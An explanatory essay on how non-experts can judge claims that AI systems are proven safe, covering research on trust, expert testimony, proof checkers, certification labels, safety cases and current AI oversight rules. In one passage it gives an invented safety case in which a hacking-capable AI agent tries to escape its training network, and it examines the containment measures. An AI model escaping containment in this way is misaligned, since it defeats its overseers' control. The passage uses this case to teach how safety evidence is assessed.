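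Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's name matters only when a reader is still unsure after reading the argument. They expect it to matter more when the reader can't follow the proof or doesn't want to spend time on it. They didn't test this, but it sounds plausible. When Grigori Perelman published a very long and difficult proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, one mathematician gave two reasons from outside the proof for thinking it must be right. Other experts would have found a mistake by then, and Perelman's earlier work had been reliable.

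Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that even mathematicians sometimes finish reading a proof without being fully convinced, and sometimes become highly confident in a claim because of examples or someone's authority.

A non-specialist reading a proof is like a mathematician reading one that is too hard to follow, but is even less able to check it. If Inglis and Mejia-Ramos are right, the reader's opinion of whoever vouches for the proof should matter a great deal. One mathematician in their first experiment said, roughly, that Gowers was reputable, so readers of his argument could assume he would mention any evidence against his claim. Few Americans trust AI company leaders enough to make the same assumption about them.

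These experiments used only respected names, so they didn't measure how much less persuasive a distrusted name would make a proof. The participants were also all mathematicians or mathematics students. A study of non-specialists could show everyone the same safety proof and attribute it at random to an AI company, a university or nobody.

### How safe must a self-driving car be?

People often reject a machine that is safer than the average human. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to imagine a ride-sharing service and give the minimum level of safety they would accept before taking a ride. Half of the 1,745 people in the analysis were asked about a self-driving car, and the other half about a car driven by a human.

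The survey explained that a car 10% safer than the average driver avoids 10% of the accidents that average drivers have, and that a car 100% safer avoids all of them. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer.

This reluctance could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on when to allow self-driving cars on the road. The study estimated that allowing them once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, partly because more driving gives engineers more data for improving the cars.

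One explanation is that people think they drive very well. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do. Someone who believes this would expect to be less safe in a car that is only 10% better than average. One of the three researchers argues in the MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that if only 2% of drivers think they are below average, only 2% will want a car that is slightly better than average.

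The survey data fit this explanation. After accounting for age, sex, ethnicity and education, the odds of accepting a self-driving car that was 75% safer were less than a quarter as high among people who thought they drove even more safely than that. But this is a correlation, and people who are anxious about accidents might both drive carefully and demand a lot from a machine.

Most drivers could also be right that they are safer than average. To use invented numbers, suppose 10 reckless drivers out of 100 cause half of all accidents. The other 90 then average 44% fewer accidents than the whole group. To deal with problems like this, a second survey asked people to compare themselves with a percentage of other drivers, since no more than half of drivers can be in the safer half. Respondents still rated themselves too highly.

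Shariff and colleagues also found that, at the 75% and 90% levels, people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver. This reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs as well as a person is called algorithm aversion. The researchers found no detectable difference at the 10% level, perhaps because so few people would accept either option.

In a third study, Shariff and colleagues tried to correct people's inflated views of their own driving so that they would demand less of self-driving cars. The researchers report that such biases are "stubbornly hard to overcome" and suggest that advocates of self-driving cars may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

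These surveys measured what people would do if a safety figure were true, not whether they would believe a company that announced it. But some respondents may have allowed for exaggeration. Someone who wants a car that avoids 40% of accidents, but expects the real improvement to be half of what the company claims, would answer 80%. An answer of 80% could come from overconfidence in one's own driving, dislike of machines, or suspicion of advertising, and each would need to be addressed differently.

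A proof may also fall well short of what people demand, even if they believe it. For example, a car might provably never hit a stationary obstacle but have as many accidents of other kinds as the average driver. If a quarter of accidents involve stationary obstacles (again an invented figure), the car is 25% safer than average. Many of the people in these surveys probably still wouldn't ride in it.

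### Too much belief, or too little?

Eriksson's experiment is the best evidence here that mathematics can impress people too much. It applies most clearly to educated people without a background in mathematics, science or technology. He didn't test people with less education, though one might expect a similar effect among them. He also cites an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in which non-experts found explanations in psychology more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, while neuroscientists did not. Civil servants, journalists and company directors often read technical claims they can't check, so they may be at more risk than people who read only the headline.

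The evidence that claims of certainty invite disbelief is weaker. In March, a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans "even if it were proven" that an AI tool was more accurate. One of the poll's researchers took this as a sign of distrust in AI. It may be, but a patient who fully accepts the proof still has a good reason to want a doctor involved. If the AI misses 5% of tumours, a doctor misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would miss only 0.5%, although two readers may also raise more false alarms.

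The surveys on self-driving cars have the same limitation. They show that many ordinary Americans won't rely on a machine just because it is safer, but not that a confident claim makes them more suspicious. Testing that would require comparing a claim of certainty with a more modest claim about the same system, and none of these studies made that comparison.

Both risks can also arise in the same person. People who read Eriksson's equation thought better of the research, which is mostly a judgement about the researchers' ability. But Americans mainly doubt AI scientists' values, not their competence, so a proof could make an AI company look cleverer without making it look more honest. Someone might think that the mathematics is brilliant and that the company has probably left something out.

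Skepticism would be a reasonable reaction to many of the claims that companies have made so far, since the gaps have usually been in what the proof covered, not in the mathematics. It is more harmful to be impressed by the mathematics and assume that the proof covers everything. A good experiment would therefore ask participants what they think a proof guarantees as well as whether they believe it. If people who read "mathematically proven safe" were more likely than people who read "tested" to think that the system could never hurt anyone, the claim of proof would have led them to believe something that had not been proved.

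## How can someone who cannot check a proof judge whether to believe it?

Someone who can't follow a proof can still look for evidence about the people who vouch for it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studies this as the problem of a novice faced with two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of her own on the subject to help her decide between them.

Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. The novice lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but she may have other reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. He suggests five places to look:

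- the experts' arguments, as far as the novice can follow them
- whether other experts agree
- how people who can assess experts rate these two, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

An invented case shows how much these can help. A company announces that it has "mathematically proved" its new AI model safe for hospitals. It publishes a 90-page technical paper and names two professors who approved the proof. A researcher at another university objects that the proof covers much less than the company claims. A hospital manager who last studied mathematics at school has an hour to decide how much of this to believe.

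The manager shouldn't set out to be convinced. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, so the manager may have spent her hour well even if she ends up unpersuaded. Opinion polls won't help her decide. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill compares relying on other people's trust to believing that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

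O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, also wrote, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." But the manager has only a company's word that there is a proof, so she still needs to trust.

### Following part of the argument

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can tell too. Nearly all of the 90 pages will be esoteric to the manager, but she may be able to understand the summary of the theorem. Suppose the theorem is that software around the model stops any message containing a patient's number from leaving the hospital's network. She needs no mathematics to see that this is about privacy, and that the model could still recommend the wrong dose of a drug. This might take ten minutes of her hour, and she probably has no better use for them.

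She can also watch how the two sides argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and gets no rebuttals back, Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, even for a listener who can't assess the rebuttals. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a simpler test: whether someone keeps repeating a claim without answering public refutations of it. She imagines someone who denies evolution and insists there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this isn't an answer. Similarly, if the critic points out that the theorem doesn't cover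 drug doses and the company replies that its model is proven safe, the manager can see that the company hasn't answered the criticism.

Anderson applies this test only where there is evidence that the two sides have engaged with each other. The company's silence would mean little on the day of the announcement, when the company may not have seen the criticism yet, but it would mean more after a month.

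### Does a second reviewer add anything?

Two professors approved the proof, but the second approval may be worth a great deal or nothing at all. Suppose the manager starts by giving the company's claim a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the first professor would approve 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. (These numbers are invented.) The approval is then four times likelier if the claim is true, so she multiplies her odds by four:

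$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.$$

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 0.5. If the second professor is just as good and works independently, their approval multiplies the odds by four again, to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

Now suppose that the second professor approves whatever the first one approves. After the first approval, the second is certain whether or not the claim is true, so learning of it multiplies the manager's odds by one and leaves the probability at 0.5. A hundred more professors who did the same wouldn't change it either.

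Goldman's general argument takes $H$ as the claim and $X$ and $Y$ as the two approvals:

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction shows how much the second reviewer's approval adds. It equals one whenever the second reviewer is equally likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false, even if that happens only 40% of the time. Many real reviewers are probably somewhere between copying and full independence. If the second professor knows of the first approval and would approve 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the fraction is 1.5 and the manager's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

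To judge whether the professors are independent, the manager can look for signs that the second could have caught a mistake the first missed. According to Goldman, the second professor could do this by working separately, or by listening to the first one's reasons and then looking for problems the first hadn't considered. She can check in a few minutes whether the professors wrote separate reports or signed the same paragraph, and whether they often publish together. Few people know both formal proofs and large AI models well, so many of those who do have probably worked together.

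News stories that repeat the press release add no evidence, like the extra copies of one newspaper in O'Neill's example. The manager could ask two chatbots to explain the paper, but if they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is little better evidence than one answer.

Even when reviewers are fully independent, the company can mislead her by choosing which ones she hears about. Suppose it asked five reviewers like the first professor and announced only that "an independent expert" approved. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one of the five approves anyway is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If it is true, at least one approval is almost certain. So the announcement is about 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and it should raise her probability from 0.2 to about 0.27 instead of 0.5.

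In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general and that the formal version relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers choose well whom to follow. If the second professor copies the first because she has seen him catch many errors in other proofs, her copying is evidence that he is reliable. The manager should then trust the first professor more, though the copying still isn't a second check of the proof.

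### Credentials, interests and track records

Credentials are easy to look up. Anderson ranks laypeople lowest, then scientists in other fields, then scientists who regularly publish in the field, and the field's leaders highest. She thinks listeners should give much more weight to people in the top few groups. But the manager has to decide which field matters. A prize-winning expert on machine learning who has never published on formal verification may rank no higher on this proof than a scientist from another field.

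Anderson tested her method on climate change, using only what someone with a high-school education could find through a simple web search. Surveys of published research, surveys of climate scientists and statements from national science academies all supported the conclusion that humans are warming the planet. A petition against that conclusion had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences.

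The method was easy to apply to climate science because thousands of researchers had been publishing on it for years. But nobody has published anything on a proof that a company announced this morning. Anderson advises suspending judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. The manager can do this and still decide, for instance, to keep the hospital's existing privacy safeguards whether or not she buys the model.

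If only one of two experts has a reason to shade the truth, Goldman would trust the other one more. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies that non-profit organisations had sponsored but only 5% of those that drug companies had sponsored. (The companies may also have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap.)

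The manager can look up who employs each expert and read any declared conflicts of interest. In AI, though, she may find that every expert has a stake in the answer. The company's scientists may own shares in it, the professors may depend on AI companies for funding or computing power, and the critic may be promoting a rival approach. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate its results to outsiders to attract money.

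Anderson also counts it against researchers if they publicise a result before making their case to other experts. This sign isn't much use in AI, because companies announce results before peer review so often that it would count against nearly all of them. She also distrusts researchers who won't share the details others need to repeat their work. This sign is more useful, because some companies do publish their proofs.

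Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can tell today whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see for themselves. Astronomers who keep getting such predictions right earn the trust of people who know no astronomy.

A prediction of safety is harder to test in this way, because a faulty model can easily go months without leaking a patient's record. AI companies also replace their models so often that a good track record may belong to a model that is no longer on sale. The manager can instead look at the company's earlier safety claims and what it did when one turned out to be wrong. She can also check whether the professors have ever publicly rejected a proof, because their approval is stronger evidence if they have.

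### What a proof checker can settle

Proofs have a great advantage over most other expert claims because a proof checker can confirm that every step follows, so nobody has to trust the author about the steps.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians took ten years to find the mistake in it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem using a computer to work through a very large number of cases. Georges Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that people could reasonably check the written part of the argument but not the computer code. Running the code again was weak evidence because it would repeat any mistake the programmers had made.

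In 2005 Gonthier completed a proof of the four color theorem that the proof checker Coq could confirm in full. *Four Color Theorem Verified in Coq* (Zach, 2005) quotes him as saying that this removed the two weakest links, which were the need to check by hand the combinatorial arguments and the programs that filled in parts of them. People still have to trust Coq, but it has checked many other proofs, so they have had many chances to notice any errors it makes.

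The Kepler conjecture is that nobody can pack equal balls more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof in 1998. The referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but they couldn't check all the computer calculations. In January 2003 Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof, which a large international team finished in 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes this proof, which uses two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle.

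HOL Light is another checker that a person can read in full, since its core has fewer than 500 lines, according to the teaching text *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*. Some people still wanted a further check. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), a critical retrospective, cites 2014 work by Mark Adams describing how to move the Kepler proof into another checker and audit it there.

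A proof checker can't establish whether a theorem matches the announcement about it. Gonthier faced a similar problem in 2000, when he formally proved that part of the four-colour code was correct but then had to ask whether he had proved the right statement about it. He solved this by formalising the whole theorem, so that a reader needs to understand only the final statement, which is short and uses basic ideas from topology. The Kepler conjecture is also easy to state, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of "safe for hospitals". The manager therefore still has to rely on someone's judgement about whether the theorem covers what she cares about.

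Suppose her starting probability of 0.2 came from an 80% chance that the steps are valid and, independently, a 25% chance that the theorem matches the announcement (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2). If a reliable checker accepts the proof, the first figure rises to nearly 100%, but the second stays at 25%, so the probability of the whole claim rises only to about 0.25. In the earlier cases of "proven" systems, too, most of the problems were in things the proof didn't cover.

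The manager probably can't run a checker herself, but she can find out whether the company has published the proof files and whether anyone outside it has run them. Authors can usually set a checker to accept certain steps without proof, which is useful while a proof is unfinished, so whoever runs the check should also report any steps accepted this way.

### Can companies game these tests, or readers misuse them?

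All these tests are open to abuse. O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because otherwise they would fool nobody. According to Anderson, the climate petition came with a report laid out to look like an article in a prestigious journal, with a false volume number. An AI company could similarly hire professors with impressive credentials, or prove something trivial so that it can advertise a "machine-checked" model. O'Neill describes how rankings gave schools a reason to choose easier exams, and a standard checklist for proofs could give companies a reason to choose easier theorems.

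A partial answer is to give more weight to signs that are riskier for a dishonest company to provide than for an honest one. A professional layout isn't such a sign, because either company can produce one just as easily. Publishing the proof files is, because an honest company risks little beyond any trade secrets, while a dishonest one risks someone finding the flaw. But more information doesn't always help. O'Neill warns that people can be overwhelmed by material they can't assess, and the manager would learn more from one person who has read the files and will answer her questions.

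Readers can also apply the tests in a biased way, judging an expert's credentials by his conclusion. Anderson reports an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans photographs of supposed climate experts and their strong academic credentials. When an expert called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same experts, with the same credentials, called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86%.

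Anderson thinks that people are able to judge experts well, but that misleading news reports, political segregation and this kind of bias stop them from doing so. She wants to change how people discuss science in public, but that won't help the manager this afternoon. If the manager already hopes to buy the model, she could ask a colleague who opposes the purchase to spend an hour on the same questions.

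A more serious problem is that a novice may need expertise to apply the tests. Anderson imagines the evolution denier giving a better answer, that two of the fossils can't be ancestors of whales because they are reptiles. This is false, but it looks like a proper reply, and a listener who knows nothing about fossils can't tell that it's wrong. A company could likewise pass her test by answering every critic with fluent technical nonsense.

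This objection seems right about long technical debates. Goldman doesn't claim to have a complete solution and calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". But the manager can sometimes avoid the technical debate by asking a question whose answer she will understand. She could ask the company, for example, whether the model could recommend ten times the right dose without violating the theorem. If the company says yes, she knows the theorem doesn't rule out such an overdose. If it says no, the critic can point to the part of the theorem that would allow one.

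### Questions to ask about an announced proof

A non-specialist can put these questions to any company that announces a proof of safety:

1. What does the theorem guarantee, in one plain sentence, and what is the worst thing that could happen without violating it?
2. Does it cover the AI model itself or only the software around it, and is it about the version now on sale?
3. What has to be true for the guarantee to hold, and how would users find out if it stopped being true?
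4. Is the proof finished, and has anyone outside the company run the published files through a proof checker?
5. Who outside the company has compared the theorem with the announcement, who paid them, and were they free to publish a negative verdict?
6. What is the best criticism so far, and how did the company answer it?
7. Which of the company's earlier safety claims turned out to be wrong, and what did it do about them?

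If there is time for only one question, it should be the first, because a company that can't answer it hasn't made a definite claim for people to believe.

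## Which checks make safety claims more believable, and which exist for AI?

Checks by outsiders seem to raise people's trust in an AI system mainly when people already trust those outsiders. No published experiment appears to have varied only who ran a safety test, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from surveys about science, experiments with certification labels, and one experiment in which a bank's AI came with a mathematical guarantee.

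### Open data and independent review

In January 2019 Pew asked Americans what makes them trust scientific findings more or less. *Americans say open access to data and independent review inspire more trust* (Funk, Hefferon and colleagues, 2019) reports that 57% trust findings more if the researchers make their data public, and 52% if an independent committee has reviewed them, while 58% trust findings less if industry funded the research. The survey had 4,464 respondents, according to The Scientist's *The Public’s Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows*, but Pew asked only some of them about researchers and the rest about practitioners such as doctors.

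Open data appealed most to people who might be able to use it. Among those who knew a lot about science, 69% said it raised their trust, compared with 40% of those who knew little. Industry funding put off 80% of the more knowledgeable group and 30% of the less knowledgeable. An AI company that publishes its proof files may therefore gain the least trust from people who can't read them, unless somebody they trust reads the files and reports back.

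These answers are also people's predictions about themselves. Someone who says that independent review matters to her may not notice whether a news story mentions any. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, instead used a vignette experiment, in which participants judged short descriptions of AI companies that varied in transparency, benevolence, use of outside standards, reliability and data quality.

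Transparency and benevolence raised trust the most. In practice, this meant explaining the technology clearly, asking for the public's views and acting on them. Following national or international standards also helped. Reliability and data quality mattered less. Prissé and colleagues attribute this to participants assuming that the technology worked well enough for their own limited use.

This fits the American surveys, in which people doubt AI scientists' values more than their competence. But it is slightly worrying as a guide to safety, because a company can explain itself clearly and listen to the public while selling a dangerous system. The features that would be most informative about the danger influenced people least.

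### Certification labels

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) tested a real label with 302 Swiss adults who matched the population on age and sex. Auditors award the label to digital services that meet 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as planning a route. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned it.

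Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. The 95% margins of error on these rises are about 2 and 1.5 points, so chance can't explain them, but the study's design might. Participants had just read about the label, and nothing else had changed, so some may have raised their ratings because they thought they were expected to. No group rated the systems twice without a label.

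Labels do worse in studies that show different versions to different people. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally didn't affect trust, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. This may be the most useful result for anyone designing a check, because a seal from an unknown body is another claim that people can't assess.

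Most people don't want the company to award the label itself. When Scharowski et al. asked who should award it, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% non-governmental organisations and 5% companies. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) had mixed feelings about self-certification and outside certification, though one wanted something central so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

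People can also misread what a label covers. In 12 interviews that preceded the Swiss survey, 11 people said the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two said this of the criteria for "fair user interaction". Some also noticed that the label didn't cover the AI's accuracy and thought this omission could encourage blind trust. Houston and Taylor (1999) found a similar problem in online shopping. A seal called WebTrust vouched for a shop's business and security practices, but it also raised shoppers' expectations of the products.

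### A "mathematically verified" financial adviser

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most closely related to safety proofs. A robo-advisor is a program that invests people's money for them. In December 2024 and January 2025, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to hand to an online bank's adviser.

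The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four advisers. Three were AIs: one presented without any information about checks; one with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation; and one with a notice that formal proofs guaranteed it worked correctly. The fourth was a certified human.

| Adviser | Participants | Trust (1–5) | Sense of understanding the adviser (1–5) | Average investment |
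|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no check mentioned | 129 | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified by TÜV | 130 | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 133 | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. On a five-point scale, trust in the verified AI was 0.12 points lower than trust in the unchecked one, with a margin of error of about 0.22 points. So the true effect is probably between a small fall and a rise of about 0.1 points.

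The paper's title raises the question of whether verification might still be decisive for how people invest. The evidence that it is decisive is weak. People gave the verified AI about €4,300 more on average than the unchecked one, but the margin of error on this difference is about €7,600. The median investment was €15,000 higher, but people tend to choose round numbers, so a few different choices can change the median a lot.

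The proof's one clear effect was to make people feel they understood the adviser better, even though the notice contained nothing about how the AI picks investments. If a safety proof has the same effect for a medical AI, patients might feel sure about what the system will do without knowing which of its actions the proof covers.

The proof may have failed to raise trust for several reasons. The notice didn't name anyone outside the bank who had checked it. It also included a warning that the proof didn't ensure proper standards and processes in the AI's work, which may have cancelled some of the reassurance. Tausch and colleagues add that they hadn't explained formal verification at length, and that participants had no real money at stake. The earlier study of seals suggests that explanation matters, because its participants understood verification seals the least but wanted verification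 the most.

Half the participants then heard that their investment had gained 10% a year over five imaginary years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. The successful advisers averaged 4.91 on a seven-point scale of dependability and the unsuccessful ones 3.42, even though the notice also mentioned market conditions. This single outcome, which was partly due to luck, affected the ratings far more than any certificate or proof did.

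The results don't clearly show that a verified adviser loses more trust than others after a failure, as it might if people had expected more of it. Trust fell by somewhat different amounts for different advisers, but follow-up tests found no reliable difference between any two of them. However, the failure was an investment loss, which is mild and didn't contradict the proof that the AI followed the client's preferences. It would be rash to assume that a hospital could call a system proven safe and lose no more trust than usual if the system harmed a patient.

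### Admitting uncertainty

Companies may fear that nobody will believe them if they admit doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants read a plain figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, and others read the same figure with a range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain.

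People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers only slightly less. Most of that drop in trust came from verbal warnings, while giving a range had little effect. This evidence suggests that an AI company would do better to publish "between 0 and 3 failures in 1,000 trials" than "some uncertainty remains". But few readers are afraid of unemployment statistics, and they may react differently to a range that includes a disaster.

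### Better choices without more trust

A good check should help people pick the right system, even if it doesn't make them trust AI more overall. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial market to study this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Participants did ten rounds of a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round they either decided for themselves or delegated the decision to one of ten AI systems. Some were "lemons", an economist's term for bad products that look like good ones.

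Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, and data quality affected how well the system handled new cases. Participants saw either no scores or only the accuracy score, except for one additional group, in the market with the most lemons, that saw both.

Seeing the accuracy score made people much better at avoiding lemons, enough to offset a doubling of lemons in the market. The improvement was smaller where lemons were most common. The score didn't make people delegate more often. The group with full information also avoided the lemons, but delegated only about 58% of its decisions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time. This caution cost them around 20% of what they could have earned by always delegating.

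So one accurate, relevant number can help people a good deal, but more information doesn't remove their general reluctance to rely on AI. The scores in the experiment were always true, but Erlei and colleagues point out that sellers in a real market have reason to disclose favorable information and hide the rest.

### How a safety case works

A single number can't describe the safety of a system that might fail in many ways. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases instead. A safety case consists of a main claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence for each one.

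In an invented example, a company wants to train an AI agent that is good at breaking into computers. Its main claim is that the agent won't damage any computer outside the training network. Nobody can test this directly, so the company divides it into three parts:

- The agent can't reach the internet.
- If it does, staff will cut it off within five minutes.
- It can't do serious damage in five minutes.

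As evidence for its claim about the internet, the company reports that an earlier model tried to escape 300 times and never succeeded. A reviewer can find two problems with this evidence without knowing more about AI than the company does. The new model may be better at escaping than the old one. Also, by the usual 95% standard, 300 failures can't rule out a success rate of up to about 1%, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. If the agent tries 10,000 times during training, a 1% success rate would mean about 100 escapes.

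The test therefore can't support the claim that the agent will never get out. The company could add a proof that its firewall blocks every address not on a short list, which would be much stronger evidence as long as the agent can't tamper with the firewall. Otherwise safety depends almost entirely on the five-minute cut-off, and the reviewer should ask how often staff have practised it and whether anyone is on duty at night.

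*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI spoke of requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Outsiders can't easily assess a company's confidence, but a reviewer could look for flaws in a written safety case if the company shared it.

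A safety case for training also has less evidence to draw on than one for a finished product. The model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from older models and from the surrounding security. Existing rules concentrate on later stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, and covers models in internal use only in some cases, when the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

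A system can have an approved safety case and still be unsafe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and an outside adviser had approved it. In *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the case was full of errors and left out the dangers behind the fire. The people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. An AI company that has already decided to release its model could easily treat its own safety case the same way.

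### Who checks AI companies now

In September 2026 the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The main advantage is that evaluators inside the company might see which experiments went wrong during training or which warnings the staff raised, which they couldn't see by testing only the finished model.

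But the promise to admit these evaluators is voluntary, so the company can decide whom to admit and could withdraw the invitation later. Working alongside the company's staff every day also makes it awkward for evaluators to accuse them of anything. David Beim of Columbia University studied bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 and found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. An embedded evaluator would be more believable with a fixed term, pay that the company can't stop, and a right to publish without its permission.

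The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Claims Journal reports that AI executives agreed to third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls instead of new federal rules. According to the Associated Press, the accord also provides for a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore a bad assessment without breaking the law.

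State law is firmer, but much of it is new. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer can comply by reporting that it involved none. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May partly to explain how it meets this law.

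California also has a registry for AI auditors. A registry can help a hospital find out who an auditor is, but being listed is only weak evidence of competence unless the state tests auditors before listing them or removes those who do bad work.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. This should be a more durable check than a promise, because a company can't drop a legal duty when the results become embarrassing. There are no results to judge it by yet. Its effectiveness will depend largely on how freely companies can choose their auditors, since a company that is required to hire one may look for one who is lenient.

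The European Union has the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if a company's answers to its questions are inadequate, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

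The Commission has been able to enforce these rules on AI models only since August 2026. It can choose whether to investigate a model, so most may never be evaluated, and the Act doesn't promise the public a full report on those that are.

In June 2026, 80% of Americans surveyed favoured giving the US federal government a similar power to block a risky AI system, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*. The table compares the checks that seem to matter to people with those that exist for AI.

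| Feature | Evidence that people care about it | Nearest existing check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company gives the verdict | Only 5% of answers in the Swiss survey wanted companies to award labels | EU evaluations, where the Commission picks the experts |
| People trust the body that gives it | Seals raised trust among those who trusted the issuer (Wischnewski and colleagues) | None by design, as it depends on who gets the job |
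| The results are public | 57% of Americans trust findings more when data are open (Funk and colleagues) | California's published summaries, which the developers write |
| A bad result has consequences | 80% of Americans favour power to block risky systems (Verasight) | EU powers to restrict or recall a model |

No existing check has all four features. Companies can most easily end the checks that have the closest access, and the EU has legal power but may rarely use it.

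### What happened when sellers paid for ratings

The main objection to labels and audits is that they can raise trust in things that don't deserve it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on credit-rating agencies to tell them how likely a bond was to be repaid. Many mortgage-backed bonds were too complicated for investors to assess, much as AI systems are for the public. The agencies gave thousands of these bonds the top rating, triple-A.

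The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's, one of the largest credit rating agencies, gave triple-A ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

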